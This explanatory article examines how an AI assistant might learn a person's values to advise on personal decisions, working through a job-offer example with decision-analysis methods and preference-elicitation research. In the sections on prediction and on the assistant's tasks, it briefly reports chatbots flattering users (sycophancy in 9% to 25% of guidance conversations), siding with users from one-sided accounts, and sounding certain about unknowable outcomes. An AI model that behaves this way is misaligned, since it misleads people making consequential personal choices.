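# Learning a person's values to advise on personal decisions: what an AI assistant needs and where it can mislead

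## What it means for an assistant to learn a person's values

An AI assistant learns a person's values by working out what they care about from what they say or how they have acted. It then uses this to advise them on personal decisions, such as whether to take a job, leave a relationship or borrow money. Most such decisions have no answer that is right for everybody. Two people with the same job offer and the same savings can reasonably choose differently, so the assistant needs to know something about the person as well as the facts.

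Suppose someone gets a job offer in another city. The job pays better and interests them more than their current one, but their partner wants to stay where the couple lives now. They explain this to an assistant and say that they put their relationship first, work second and income third. What should the assistant recommend?

The person puts the relationship first, and the partner wants to stay. That ranking supports turning the job down only if moving would actually damage the relationship, and only if "first" means that no gain at work could make up for the damage. The person has told the assistant neither, and may never have thought about the second.

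### How many people ask for such advice

Kashmir Hill's article "A.I. Is His Wingman" (The New York Times, 29 November 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI document put life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) relays that nearly half of those conversations concerned relationships and other interpersonal problems, and that an employee, not the company, gave the document to the newspaper.

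The share is lower in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study of the company's own chatbot. Anthropic's researchers sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. Roughly 6% of these sought personal guidance. The researchers counted only conversations in which users asked what they specifically should do in their personal life, not requests for facts or general opinions. OpenAI has not published its document, so the gap between 15% and 6% may come as much from different definitions as from different users.

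Health and wellness made up 27% of the guidance conversations Anthropic classified, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The job offer fits three of those categories. Anthropic classified each conversation by its main topic, so the breakdown doesn't show how often one decision involves several areas of a person's life.

Surveys, which count people instead of conversations, give larger numbers. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 68% had asked AI for advice of some kind (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). The best figures for American adults come from a May 2026 survey reported in *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026). In the previous six months, 27% of adult internet users had used a chatbot for at least one of a list of companionship purposes.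 Of that group, 67% had sought advice on health, fitness or lifestyle, and 41% had sought help with major financial questions. So at least 18% of adult internet users had asked for health or lifestyle advice, and at least 11% for help with a major financial question. The true shares are probably higher, because researchers asked these questions only of people in the companionship group.

Many of these requests, such as how to treat a sprained ankle, can be answered without knowing the user's values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, looked for requests in which two values conflict, as they do in the job offer. They sampled 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and found such a conflict in 25% of the requests for personal advice. Those requests presumably include many of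 the decisions that people find hardest.

### What the assistant has to work out first

To advise on the job offer, the assistant has to learn what matters to the person and how much. The ranking shows only the order, so income might be a close third or a very distant one. It also doesn't show why income matters. One person might want a higher salary to stop worrying about rent, and another might want it as a sign that they have succeeded. If the new city is expensive, the raise may not help the first person, but the second may still want it.

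The assistant also has to predict what each option will bring, such as whether the partner would follow in a year or whether the work will still be interesting after six months. Even with a perfect understanding of someone's values, it will advise badly if it gets these predictions wrong. Predicting is hard for a chatbot because it usually gets only one person's account. The failures Anthropic recorded in relationship conversations included cases where Claude agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong, with only the user's account to go on. In the job case, the assistant gets the partner's reasons for staying from someone who may already want to leave.

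The assistant must then combine the two. A common way is to score how well each option serves the relationship, the work and the income, weight each score by how much that consideration matters to the person, and add up the results. The method is simple, but the result depends heavily on the weights, and merely ranking the considerations by importance does not supply them.

Finally, the assistant has to recognise when it is too unsure to recommend anything. According to Faisal, OpenAI's model behaviour team warned that ChatGPT could start analysing a relationship before it had enough context, and could sound certain about things nobody can know, such as whether a former partner will love the user again. In the job-offer example, the equivalent question would be "Will we last if I go?"

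How an assistant should handle doubt depends on where the doubt comes from. If the assistant is unsure how much the person cares about income, it can ask. If it is unsure whether the relationship would survive the distance, asking may only produce a guess, and the honest response is to say that the recommendation depends on something nobody knows.

### Values, preferences and utility functions

Research on advice needs to distinguish values from preferences, though everyday speech uses the words almost interchangeably. A value is something a person treats as important across many situations, such as security, independence or care for others. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), which opens with a dilemma much like this job offer, adds that the importance of a value is relative. Nearly everyone cares about both advancement and their relationships, and how much a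 person values one relative to the other guides their choice.

A preference is a ranking of one option above another in a particular choice, such as one job over another. It may rest on several values and on beliefs about the options, so it can reverse when those beliefs change even if the values don't. For example, a person who learns that the new employer allows remote work may come to prefer the new job without caring any less about their partner.

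A utility function represents a person's preferences by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Only the order of the numbers matters when the outcome of each option is known. When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter too, because they help determine whether a small chance of something terrible outweighs a large chance of something mildly pleasant.

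The evidence for such a function comes in two forms. Stated preferences are what a person says they want or prioritise, such as "relationship first". Revealed preferences are what their choices suggest they want. If this person has already moved twice for work over a partner's objections, their choices suggest a different order of priorities from the one they gave. That evidence is not conclusive, since they may have moved because they had no other income, or may have regretted moving.

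Preference elicitation means asking questions or offering choices to learn what a person wants. For example, an assistant might ask, "Would you still take the job if it paid what you earn now?" A yes would suggest that the work itself is enough to attract this person, and that a higher salary elsewhere is unlikely to change their mind.

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people value instead of being given a fixed goal. The idea comes from work on much more powerful systems than a personal adviser. LessWrong, a forum with a long record of writing on AI risk, traces it to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper "Learning What to Value". Dewey's worry was that a system trained to maximise a particular reward could pursue that reward in ways that diverge from what people care about. His alternative was to give the system a pool of possible utility functions, with a probability attached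 to each, and to let it revise the probabilities as it gathers evidence. It then scores each action by an average:

score of an action = Σ P(U | evidence) × U(outcome of the action), summed over every candidate function U

In the job case, any serious strain on the relationship might outweigh any gain at work under one candidate function, while under another the relationship matters only when the options are otherwise close. Both functions fit the person's ranking. If both lead to turning the job down, the assistant does not need to find out which is correct. Otherwise, the recommendation depends on how probable each function is, and the assistant has a good reason to ask another question.

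Even for a single user, someone has to put the candidate utility functions on a common scale before the formula can average them, and the person's preferences alone do not determine how. Multiplying every number in a utility function by ten leaves the preferences it describes unchanged but makes the function count ten times as much in the sum.

### The Schwartz values and their questionnaire

A system that learns values also needs a vocabulary for them. Researchers studying advice most often use a list of 19 basic values drawn up by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and colleagues, which includes achievement, personal security, tradition and care for the people one is close to. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle so that neighbouring values have compatible motives and opposite values conflict. People tend to endorse neighbouring values together, while pursuing one value usually makes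 it harder to pursue those opposite it. The 19 values fall into four larger groups, which Rahman and colleagues divide into a personal and a social half.

| Group | Examples of values in it | Focus | What it could weigh in the job offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independence of thought and action, stimulation | Personal | More interesting work, a new city |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, control of resources | Personal | Higher pay, advancement |
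| Conservation | Security, tradition | Social | Keeping a settled life |
| Self-transcendence | Care for people close to one, concern for others' welfare | Social | The partner's wish to stay |

The person's own ranking looks less clear when compared with this table, because relationship, work and income are areas of life, and each can serve several values. "Work second" could express achievement or independence. "Relationship first" could express care for the partner or a wish for the security of a shared home, and those two motives lead to different advice if the partner turns out to be unhappy in the present city too.

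Researchers usually measure the 19 values with the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has 57 items, three for each value. Each item briefly describes a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to look after those close to them. Respondents rate how similar that person is to themselves on a scale from 1 to 6. Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe the scoring as averaging the ratings for each value, then expressing the result relative to the respondent's own average.

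The last step changes the results a good deal. Suppose one respondent gives all three achievement items a 5 and averages 5 over the whole questionnaire, while a second gives them a 4 but averages only 3.2. The raw ratings make the first look more ambitious. Once each person's average is subtracted, the first scores 0 on achievement and the second scores +0.8, because only the second rates achievement above their own average. The adjustment removes differences in how generously people use the scale, but also any real difference in how strongly they care about things overall. It forces the 19 scores to sum to zero, so nobody can score high on everything.

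Poole and Jahanbakhsh give a good reason for building an adviser on a profile like this. Personal decisions often involve new situations, such as an unfamiliar job offer. A record of how someone behaved in earlier, narrower situations may not apply to these, but their values should. Rahman and colleagues complicate this argument. In the research they review, a person's broad hierarchy of values changes slowly, over years, but the priorities active during a particular judgement depend on context, and these priorities best predict the choice. A questionnaire filled in months earlier may therefore describe the person well but miss the priorities that affect their current decision.

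The profile also does not specify how much of one thing a person would give up for another. An assistant cannot infer from a person's high score for caring about those close to them how much extra salary would compensate for a year apart from their particular partner.

### Predicting, matching and recommending

An assistant that has learned something about a person could use it to predict what they will choose, to match what they say they value, or to recommend what would be good for them. These three uses often lead to the same answer, so they are easy to confuse, but with the job offer they can lead to different ones.

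If a person has twice moved for work over a partner's objections, a system built to predict their choice should forecast that they will accept another job that requires moving. It should count habit, impatience and flattery from the recruiter as evidence, since all of these affect what people do. Anyone can check the forecast by waiting to see what the person does. But "you will probably go" adds little as advice, and a recommendation based on it would steer the person toward their old habits, including any they regret.

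A system built to match the person's stated values would start from "relationship first" and lean towards staying. Poole and Jahanbakhsh explicitly choose this aim. They write that they want the priorities expressed in a response to reflect the user's value profile, and that they are not trying to predict users' choices or maximise agreement with users' decisions. This aim is measurable too, by comparing the response with the questionnaire. A response can score well even if the user ignores it and moves.

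Recommending what would be good for the person might mean saying something that fits neither their past conduct nor their ranking. If they described the partner's every wish in detail and their own in half a sentence, a good adviser would point that out. The best option may also be one they never mentioned, such as asking the employer for two days a week in the new city. A value profile alone cannot establish what would be good for them, because Schwartz's framework describes what people prioritise, not whether those priorities serve them well. Philosophers disagree about what a good life consists in. If it consists in getting what one would want when fully informed, then matching a well-informed person's values comes close to doing them good. If it consists in happiness, or in things such as friendship and achievement whether or not one wants them, then what matches a person's values can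 differ from what is good for them.

A chatbot can agree with users without helping them. Anthropic measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, and found it in 9% of guidance conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships. Measuring whether guidance helps people is much harder. Anthropic considers what good AI guidance means, and how to measure it, open questions. Chat transcripts do not show what people did next or how it turned out, and Anthropic proposes interviewing users afterwards. Until someone does that on a large scale, most available measurements will be of prediction or matching, and a high score on either is weak evidence that the person with the job offer would be better off for having asked.

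## From ranked priorities to a recommendation

A ranking such as "relationship first, work second, income third" is about the least information a person can give an assistant about their priorities. Decision analysts, who help people choose by putting numbers on what matters to them, have worked for half a century on turning such rankings into recommendations. Their standard method takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but for the job offer it can lead to a recommendation either to stay or to move, depending on how the assistant fills in the information missing from the ranking.

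### Scores, weights and a sum

The standard method is the additive model, which puts the earlier idea of scoring, weighting and adding up into a formula:

U(a) = Σ w_i × v_i(a), summed over every consideration i

Here v_i(a) is the score of option a on consideration i, from 0 to 1, and w_i is the weight of that consideration. The weights sum to 1.

To interpret the scores, someone has to decide what 0 and 1 stand for. Suppose that on the relationship scale, 0 is separation and 1 is the best this couple could realistically hope for. On the work scale, 0 is a job the person would dread and 1 is the best job they could expect to get. On the income scale, 0 is $30,000 a year and 1 is $80,000. The current job pays $50,000 and the new one $70,000, so their income scores are 0.4 and 0.8. The other scores are guesses about how each option would turn out.

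| Option | Relationship | Work | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Moving | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Scores for three or more considerations can be added only if the considerations are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that the trade-offs a person would make among some of them don't depend on the level of the others. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa discuss this condition in their 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives, and Smith and Dyer (2021) restate it in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*. The job offer could easily break it. Someone might accept $10,000 less for more interesting work while a partner shares the rent, but refuse the same exchange if they lived alone. No fixed set of weights can represent that trade-off, because it depends on the relationship. The UK government's guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options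 appraisal of economic cases* (2024) describes a warning sign, which is that people asked to score one criterion reply that "it depends on" another.

Smith and Dyer mainly argue that even the independence condition does not justify the usual practice of scoring each consideration separately. In their example, which also includes spending (held fixed here), a person values a future by multiplying its quality by the square root of its length in years. These preferences satisfy the condition, so an additive model can represent them, but it adds logarithms. If asked what quality of life lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, this person would naturally say 0.6, but the midpoint for the additive model is 0.447, where both halves of the improvement are worth the same sacrifice in years.

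The error can reverse a recommendation. Suppose an assistant takes the answer of 0.6 at face value, scores years in the same way and weights the two scores equally. It will rank two years in perfect health above eighteen years at a quality of 0.5, although the person prefers the eighteen. Something similar could happen with the job offer if good work is worth little to this person when they are miserable at home, because adding the scores would still count the work fully in favor of moving. The calculations below assume that adding the scores is valid, which an assistant would have to check.

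### Turning the ranking into weights

The ranking requires only that the relationship weigh at least as much as work, and work at least as much as income. Infinitely many sets of weights fit. A popular way to pick one is the rank-order centroid formula, which for n considerations gives the one in position i the weight

w_i = (1/n) × Σ 1/k, summed over k from i to n

With three considerations, the first gets (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.611, the second (1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.278 and the third (1/3)/3 = 0.111.

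These weights are the average of all the weights that fit the ranking. Llamazares (2024) shows in *Ranking voting systems and surrogate weights* that the sets of three weights that fit form a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). At the first corner only the relationship counts, and at the last all three considerations count equally, which the ranking only just allows. The average of all the sets in the triangle equals the average of its three corners. For the first weight, that is the average of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, or 0.611, as in the formula. The same reasoning works for longer lists.

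With centroid weights, staying scores 0.611 × 0.8 + 0.278 × 0.3 + 0.111 × 0.4 = 0.617 and moving scores 0.583, so the assistant would recommend staying. But weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 fit the same ranking and give staying 0.545 and moving 0.655, so the ranking alone does not determine which option scores higher.

The ranking is almost no help in making this decision. Staying wins over about 53% of the triangle of weights consistent with the ranking, and moving wins over the other 47%. Staying always wins if the relationship carries more than 0.6 of the total weight, and moving always wins if it carries less than about 0.56. A person who puts their relationship first could easily be on either side, and probably could not say which.

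Other rules for turning ranks into weights give different results from the centroid formula here. With three priorities, the rank-sum rule makes the weights proportional to 3, 2 and 1, and the rank-reciprocal rule makes them proportional to 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The sum-reciprocal rule combines the two.

| Rule | Weights | Staying | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.611, 0.278, 0.111 | 0.617 | 0.583 |
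| Rank reciprocal | 0.545, 0.273, 0.182 | 0.591 | 0.609 |
| Sum reciprocal | 0.522, 0.304, 0.174 | 0.578 | 0.622 |
| Rank sum | 0.500, 0.333, 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.633 |
| Equal weights | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.700 |

Only the centroid rule recommends staying. Its reputation rests largely on simulations. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (Barron and Barrett, 1996), for example, reports that the centroid rule identified the best option more accurately than the other rank-based formulas tested. Such simulations typically draw a person's "true" weights at random from the set that fits the ranking, which favours the centroid rule because it uses the centre of that set.

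Real people's weights do not seem to be spread so evenly. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* (Burk and Nehring, 2023) compared eight formulas with a large sample of weights that analysts elicited in real decisions. The sum-reciprocal rule came closest on average, and the centroid rule did relatively poorly. For the same person with the same ranking, an assistant that followed this evidence would recommend moving, and one that followed the simulations would recommend staying.

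A better solution is to ask how many times more one consideration matters than another, instead of asking only for a ranking. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (Jia, Fischer and Dyer, 1998) simulated people who answer this question with random errors. Weights from these ratios led to better choices than weights from rankings when the errors were small or moderate, and did equally well when the errors were large. The paper concludes that the ratios are usually worth the extra effort. But the simulated errors cancel out on average, whereas people's errors tend to go in one direction when they judge importance directly.

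### How far the options differ

An assistant that knows income matters most to someone must also know how much the options differ in income before deciding how much weight to give income. If two jobs pay $70,000 and $70,500, even someone who cares most about money should give the difference almost no weight. The UK government's guide makes the same point about buying a family car. Safety may be the most important criterion in general, but if all the cars being considered are about equally safe, it should barely affect the choice.

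In the additive model, a weight measures the value of going from 0 to 1 on a scale, so changing the ends of the scale changes what the weight means. Suppose the person's weights are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. On the original scales, moving beats staying by 0.61 to 0.59. Analysts often stretch each scale so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. The income scale then covers $20,000 instead of $50,000, so the analyst should shrink its weight in proportion and then rescale the weights to sum to 1. If the assistant stretches the scales but keeps the old weights, staying wins by 0.55 to 0.45, even though the person and the jobs are the same.

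People do not make this correction well. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested it with three ways of asking about weights. As Baron (2000) describes the study in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, participants considering job offers judged how important a difference in starting salary ($25,000 against $35,000) was relative to a difference in holiday (either 10 against 20 days or 5 against 25). The second holiday difference is twice the first, so its weight relative to salary should have doubled. When participants simply rated importance, the weight did not rise at all.

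*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects results from several such experiments. Some used an index on which 0 means people ignore the range and 1 means they adjust fully for it. Fischer's participants scored 0.12 when they rated importance directly. The average was 0.34 in the experiments reported in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993). Most of the studies Monat lists found weak sensitivity to range or none, though one, which did not calculate the index, reported relatively high sensitivity.

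Baron connects this to a wider insensitivity to quantity. In one study he cites, people would pay only about 20% more for a car safety device that reduced their risk of injury three times as much. He suggests that such findings may all reflect a tendency to give the same answer whatever the question. A user who types "income matters most" into a chatbot is judging importance directly. Judgements of this kind responded least to range in Fischer's experiments, so the chatbot should not treat the statement as a weight.

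In swing weighting, the person judges how much the differences between the actual options matter. In the job case, the assistant could start by describing a hypothetical outcome with the worse level of each factor: the relationship strained by the move, the present work and the present salary. It then asks which of the three the person would most like to raise to its better level. Suppose they choose the relationship. The assistant gives that improvement 100 points and asks them to score the improvement in work and the extra $20,000 relative to it. They answer 80 and 30.

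Staying provides the improvement worth 100, and moving provides the other two, which are worth 110 together. Moving therefore scores slightly higher, even though the relationship is still the person's first priority.

Someone who cares more about their relationship than about work could still choose work at the first question without contradicting their ranking, because the move would change their work more. With weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 on the original scales, the difference in work is worth 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21 and the difference in the relationship is worth 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18.

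With only two options, swing weighting adds little that the person could not work out alone. It amounts to asking whether the loss at home is bigger than the gains in work and income combined, but it breaks that question into parts the person can think about one at a time. With five job offers, the same few answers would be enough to rank them all.

Swing weighting reduces the range problem but does not remove it. Fischer's participants scored 0.62 on the index with swing weights, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they directly traded one thing off against another. Monat shows that 0.62 can be too low. In his example, a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 chooses among three cars whose prices differ by at most $200. With weights adjusted to that degree, the cheapest car scores 5.07, while the best car, which has clearly better fuel economy, performance and style, scores 4.94.

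Monat's solution is to keep the scales fixed, with endpoints drawn from the person's experience, and to use ordinary importance weights. The job-offer table works this way. He tried it on 42 students and staff with a similar set of cars, and none ranked the cheapest car above a slightly more expensive one that had better fuel economy and style and equal performance. With swing weights, six did. Two-thirds preferred giving importance weights. However, Monat chose cases in which a heavily weighted attribute barely varied, which are the hardest cases for swing weighting.

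Fixed scales also have a weakness. Monat's participants put the price they would call very poor anywhere from $22,000 to $60,000. An importance weight on such a scale still measures the value of going from one end to the other, and is reliable only if the person has those ends in mind when answering. I therefore expect fixed scales to help most when the assistant states the ends in the question, which makes it a kind of swing question.

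As another safeguard, Baron suggests asking people in more than one way and showing them where their answers conflict. In his and his colleagues' studies of health decisions, participants raised no serious objections to such checks, and different measures agreed better after people revised their answers. An assistant could do this with little effort. For example, someone who gives the relationship 100 points, work 80 and salary 30 should turn the job down if it came without the raise, because 80 is less than 100. If they say they would take it anyway, the assistant can point out the mismatch and ask which answer they stand by.

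### Values that share no scale

All these methods assume that the person has weights and that the difficulty is finding them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that this is often untrue. A utility function gives every option a number, so it always ranks one of two options higher or ranks them equal. It cannot represent what they call a preferential gap, where a person neither prefers one option nor considers the two equally good. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone might fully understand both futures and still have no rate at which they would exchange freedom for security.

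Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose describing human decisions in three stages: evaluate, commensurate, then decide. In the job case, the person first judges the options separately on each value, finding that staying is better for the relationship and moving is better for work. They then try to combine these judgements, which may succeed for some pairs of options and fail for others. Finally, they act on whatever ordering they have. In the additive model, the second stage always succeeds because the weights always produce a total. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues intend the stages to describe people rather than to serve as a design for AI systems, but an assistant could still use them to ask whether the person has ever weighed their relationship against their work or has only thought about each separately.

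Ruth Chang (2025), in the draft paper *Aligning AI with Human Values*, argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal; she calls such options "on a par". Suppose the person has thought hard about the job offer and judges neither option better. If the options were equal, another $500 a year should make moving the better choice. If the person still judges neither better after the raise, the options were not equal. Yet the person can still choose between them for good reasons, so Chang does not accept that they are incomparable. Options on a par typically differ greatly in kind but fall in the same general range of overall value.

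One objection is that the person simply doesn't know which option is better. In the additive model, that ignorance could produce the same behaviour. Across the weights that fit the ranking, staying can score up to 0.4 higher than moving or up to 0.2 lower. An extra $500 raises moving's income score by 0.01 and its total by at most 0.0033. Someone unsure of their own weights still couldn't tell which option was better after such a small change, even if one really were.

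Chang replies with a case in which ignorance seems impossible. A person tasting jasmine tea and rooibos is the authority on which they enjoy more at that moment. They may still judge that neither tastes better, even after one is slightly improved. She also denies that hard choices come from vague concepts. People may settle a vague case by stipulating a definition or tossing a coin, but nobody should place a child in foster care that way. Her argument against ignorance relies mostly on the tea example, which is open to doubt. People may not know their own tastes precisely enough to rule out a small difference, and they could be wrong about far more when choosing between two possible lives.

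The disagreement affects what an assistant should do next. If the person has weights they haven't yet worked out, further questions should help. If the options are on a par, further questions may only lead them to make up numbers. The assistant cannot easily tell which is the case, because in both, people hesitate and a small raise doesn't settle the choice.

Chang's second complaint, which does not depend on parity, is that engineers often adjust a system's weights until its results look right in a few cases, and then apply those weights to new ones. She thinks people should compare particular options first and derive any general weights from those comparisons. The range experiments support a practical version of this view. The points someone assigns to a $20,000 difference between two jobs do not carry over to two jobs that differ by $2,000.

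### Reporting which options survive

An assistant can respond to these doubts by not choosing weights. It can discard any option that another option beats under every weighting that fits the person's ranking, and report the rest. To check whether one option beats another under all these weightings, the assistant only needs to compare them at the corners of the triangle, because Llamazares's geometry implies that the gap between them is largest and smallest at corners.

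In the original case, this rules out neither option, because staying is better at the first corner and moving is better at the other two. The assistant would tell the person, accurately, that their ranking is compatible with either choice.

The method works better with more options. Suppose the employer would accept two days a week in the new city, and this arrangement scores 0.7 for the relationship, 0.7 for work and 0.75 for income.

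| Weights (relationship, work, income) | Staying | Moving | Two days a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The part-time arrangement beats moving in every row, so the assistant can rule out moving using only the ranking and the scores, even though moving scores higher on both work and income. Staying is still an option, but it wins only if the relationship carries about 80% of the total weight. To find out whether it does, the assistant can ask whether the slightly closer relationship is worth more to the user than much better work and $17,500 a year. Most people would find this easier to answer than a question about percentages.

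If several options survive and the person still wants a single recommendation, the assistant needs a rule for choosing among them. *On Ordinal Information-Based Weighting Methods and Comparison Analyses* (2024) lists several. A cautious rule picks the option with the best worst-case score, an optimistic one picks the option with the best possible score, and a third minimises the most the person could lose by choosing wrongly. In the original choice between staying and moving, all three pick staying, because they depend only on extreme weightings and staying does best when work and income count for nothing, a set of priorities hardly anyone has. Four of the five weighting rules in the earlier table recommend moving, so the recommendation depends partly on which rule the assistant's designer chose.

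Checking every weighting also doesn't test the scores, which may be the larger source of doubt. If the partner would follow within a year, moving might score 0.8 for the relationship instead of 0.4. Moving would then do at least as well as staying under every weighting that fits the ranking, so the person's priorities would no longer affect the choice. The UK government's guide recommends testing a result against different scores as well as different weights. Doing so for the job offer would show that talking to the partner is likely to help more than refining the person's priorities.

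Reporting the survivors answers part of the objection about values with no common scale, because an assistant that withholds a ranking when different weights give different results leaves room for preferential gaps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend studying similar representations, including utilities that are ranges instead of single numbers, because they can make hard choices explicit. Chang also suggests that weights could be intervals. But the range of weights in the job case is wide because the assistant has learned so little, and one more well-chosen question could narrow it. The range Chang has in mind would remain even if the assistant knew everything about the person.

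Chang wants a machine that reaches such a case to label it a hard choice and return it to the person. They may then commit to one option, which in her view can give them a new reason for choosing it. Even an accurate prediction of what they would commit to cannot replace the commitment, because the reason exists only if they make it. Even someone who rejects this theory can apply her proposal to the job offer. If the person understands the question about the $17,500 and still cannot answer it, the assistant should tell them that both options remain reasonable, instead of using the centroid formula to choose.

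## Choosing which questions to ask

A ranking leaves the assistant with a triangle of possible weights, and staying is the best option in only about half of it. Asking questions can narrow the range, but people will answer only a limited number. Bayesian preference elicitation is a method for choosing the questions that narrow it fastest. As in Dewey's version of value learning, the assistant assigns a probability to each of many candidates, which here are sets of weights. After each answer, it raises the probability of the sets that made that answer likely and lowers the probability of the rest. It then asks the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most.

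### How much one answer teaches

To update its probabilities, the assistant has to know how likely each answer is under each set of weights. If people always chose the option with the higher total score, one answer would eliminate every set that disagreed with it. But people misread questions and waver between close options, so most systems use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and allows for mistakes:

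P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(a) − U(b)) / T))

U is an option's total score, and T measures how noisy the person's choices are. The person almost always picks the higher-scoring option when T is near 0, and chooses almost at random when T is very large. At intermediate values of T, they make most of their mistakes when the scores are close.

Suppose the assistant gives a 50% probability to each of two sets of weights from the previous section. Staying scores 0.033 more than moving under the first set (0.611, 0.278, 0.111) and 0.110 less under the second (0.45, 0.35, 0.20). The person says they would stay.

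With T = 0.5, that answer had a probability of 51.7% under the first set and 44.5% under the second. Because the two sets started out equally likely, the new probability of the first is 0.517 / (0.517 + 0.445), or about 54%, so the assistant has learned almost nothing. With T = 0.05, the answer had a probability of 66.1% under the first set and 10.0% under the second, and the probability of the first set rises to about 87%.

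Both calculations use the same person and the same answer, so the difference in how much the assistant learns comes from the assumed noise. At T = 0.5, it would need about 13 answers like this one to become as confident as it would after one answer at T = 0.05. Those answers would also have to be independent. Someone who underestimates how lonely a new city can be will probably make the same mistake every time, and the assistant will count each repetition as new evidence.

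Setting T too low lets one careless answer nearly determine the result, and setting it too high makes people answer far more questions than necessary. Baron's advice to ask in more than one way would also help, because the designer could set T according to how often the answers change.

### Picking the next question

The usual measure of a question's worth is its expected information gain. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit when two candidates are equally likely and 0 when one is certain:

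gain from a question = entropy now − Σ P(answer) × entropy after that answer, summed over the possible answers

The assistant works out what it would believe after each possible answer, averages the remaining uncertainty, and subtracts that from its present uncertainty. With the same two weight sets and T = 0.05, three questions about the job offer compare like this:

| Question | Chance of choosing the first option, first weight set | Same, second weight set | Expected gain |
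|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, or move? | 66% | 10% | 0.26 bits |
| Stay, or move without the raise? | 83% | 35% | 0.17 bits |
| Two days a week in the new city, or move? | 92% | 75% | 0.04 bits |

The last question is nearly useless because both weight sets favour the part-time arrangement. The first has the highest expected information gain, but it is the decision itself, and a person who could answer it reliably would not need the assistant. The second is probably the best to ask. Expected information gain measures how well an answer would separate the candidates, but it does not account for whether the person can answer.

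Choosing questions carefully can greatly reduce the number needed. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) simulated people with fixed weights on six considerations. Their method begins with questions that divide the range of weights still possible near its middle. It needed at most about 50 questions to estimate the weights closely, while 250 random questions were not enough.

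### Language models as interviewers

These methods need someone to list the considerations and describe the options beforehand. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, used a language model to do this. In their method, GATE, GPT-4 interviews a person and then predicts their judgements. They tested it with 388 participants on three subjects: which articles people would read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. After five minutes of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 predicted people's answers on all three subjects better than it did from descriptions they had written themselves, although the sample was too small to confirm this for the moral questions.

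Participants also reported that the interviews raised considerations they had not anticipated. This helps because people can leave things out when they describe their preferences in writing. For example, one person wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

GPT-4 kept no explicit record of its uncertainty. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) introduced OPEN, which combines a language model with a Bayesian model. The language model lists ten features that might matter and words the questions, while the Bayesian model tracks how much weight the person gives each feature and picks each question by expected information gain. In a test on news articles, with about 40 people for each version, OPEN predicted people's choices better than a language model that saw the same answers, and better than people's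 own rankings of the features did.

OPEN could ask only either/or questions because it had no way to turn an open-ended answer into weights. When a language model made the predictions, open-ended questions worked far better than either/or ones.

### GUIDE

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) extends OPEN to handle free-form answers and several other kinds of evidence. Its system recommends investment portfolios. It keeps 200 candidate sets of weights, each with a probability, and measures its uncertainty about how the person would rank the portfolios. A question therefore isn't useful if it only distinguishes between sets of weights that give the same ranking.

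GUIDE first spends at least two rounds finding out which considerations matter to the person. It then mixes questions about which of two portfolios the person prefers, which of two considerations matters more, and whether they have rules, such as a maximum level of risk. It interprets portfolio choices using the Bradley–Terry model with T = 0.5, so a choice between portfolios with similar scores shifts its estimate of the person's values only slightly.

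Weights cannot express a rule like that, because in a weighted sum a high enough return can make up for any risk. GUIDE therefore stores rules separately. A hard rule removes every portfolio that breaks it before GUIDE makes its recommendation. A soft rule lowers the probability of weight sets that conflict with it. If a portfolio that breaks a stated rule ranks highly, GUIDE may ask whether the rule is absolute and where the limit is. If the person's choices keep breaking a hard rule, GUIDE downgrades it. In the job offer example, "I won't live apart from my partner for more than a year" would be worth storing as a rule.

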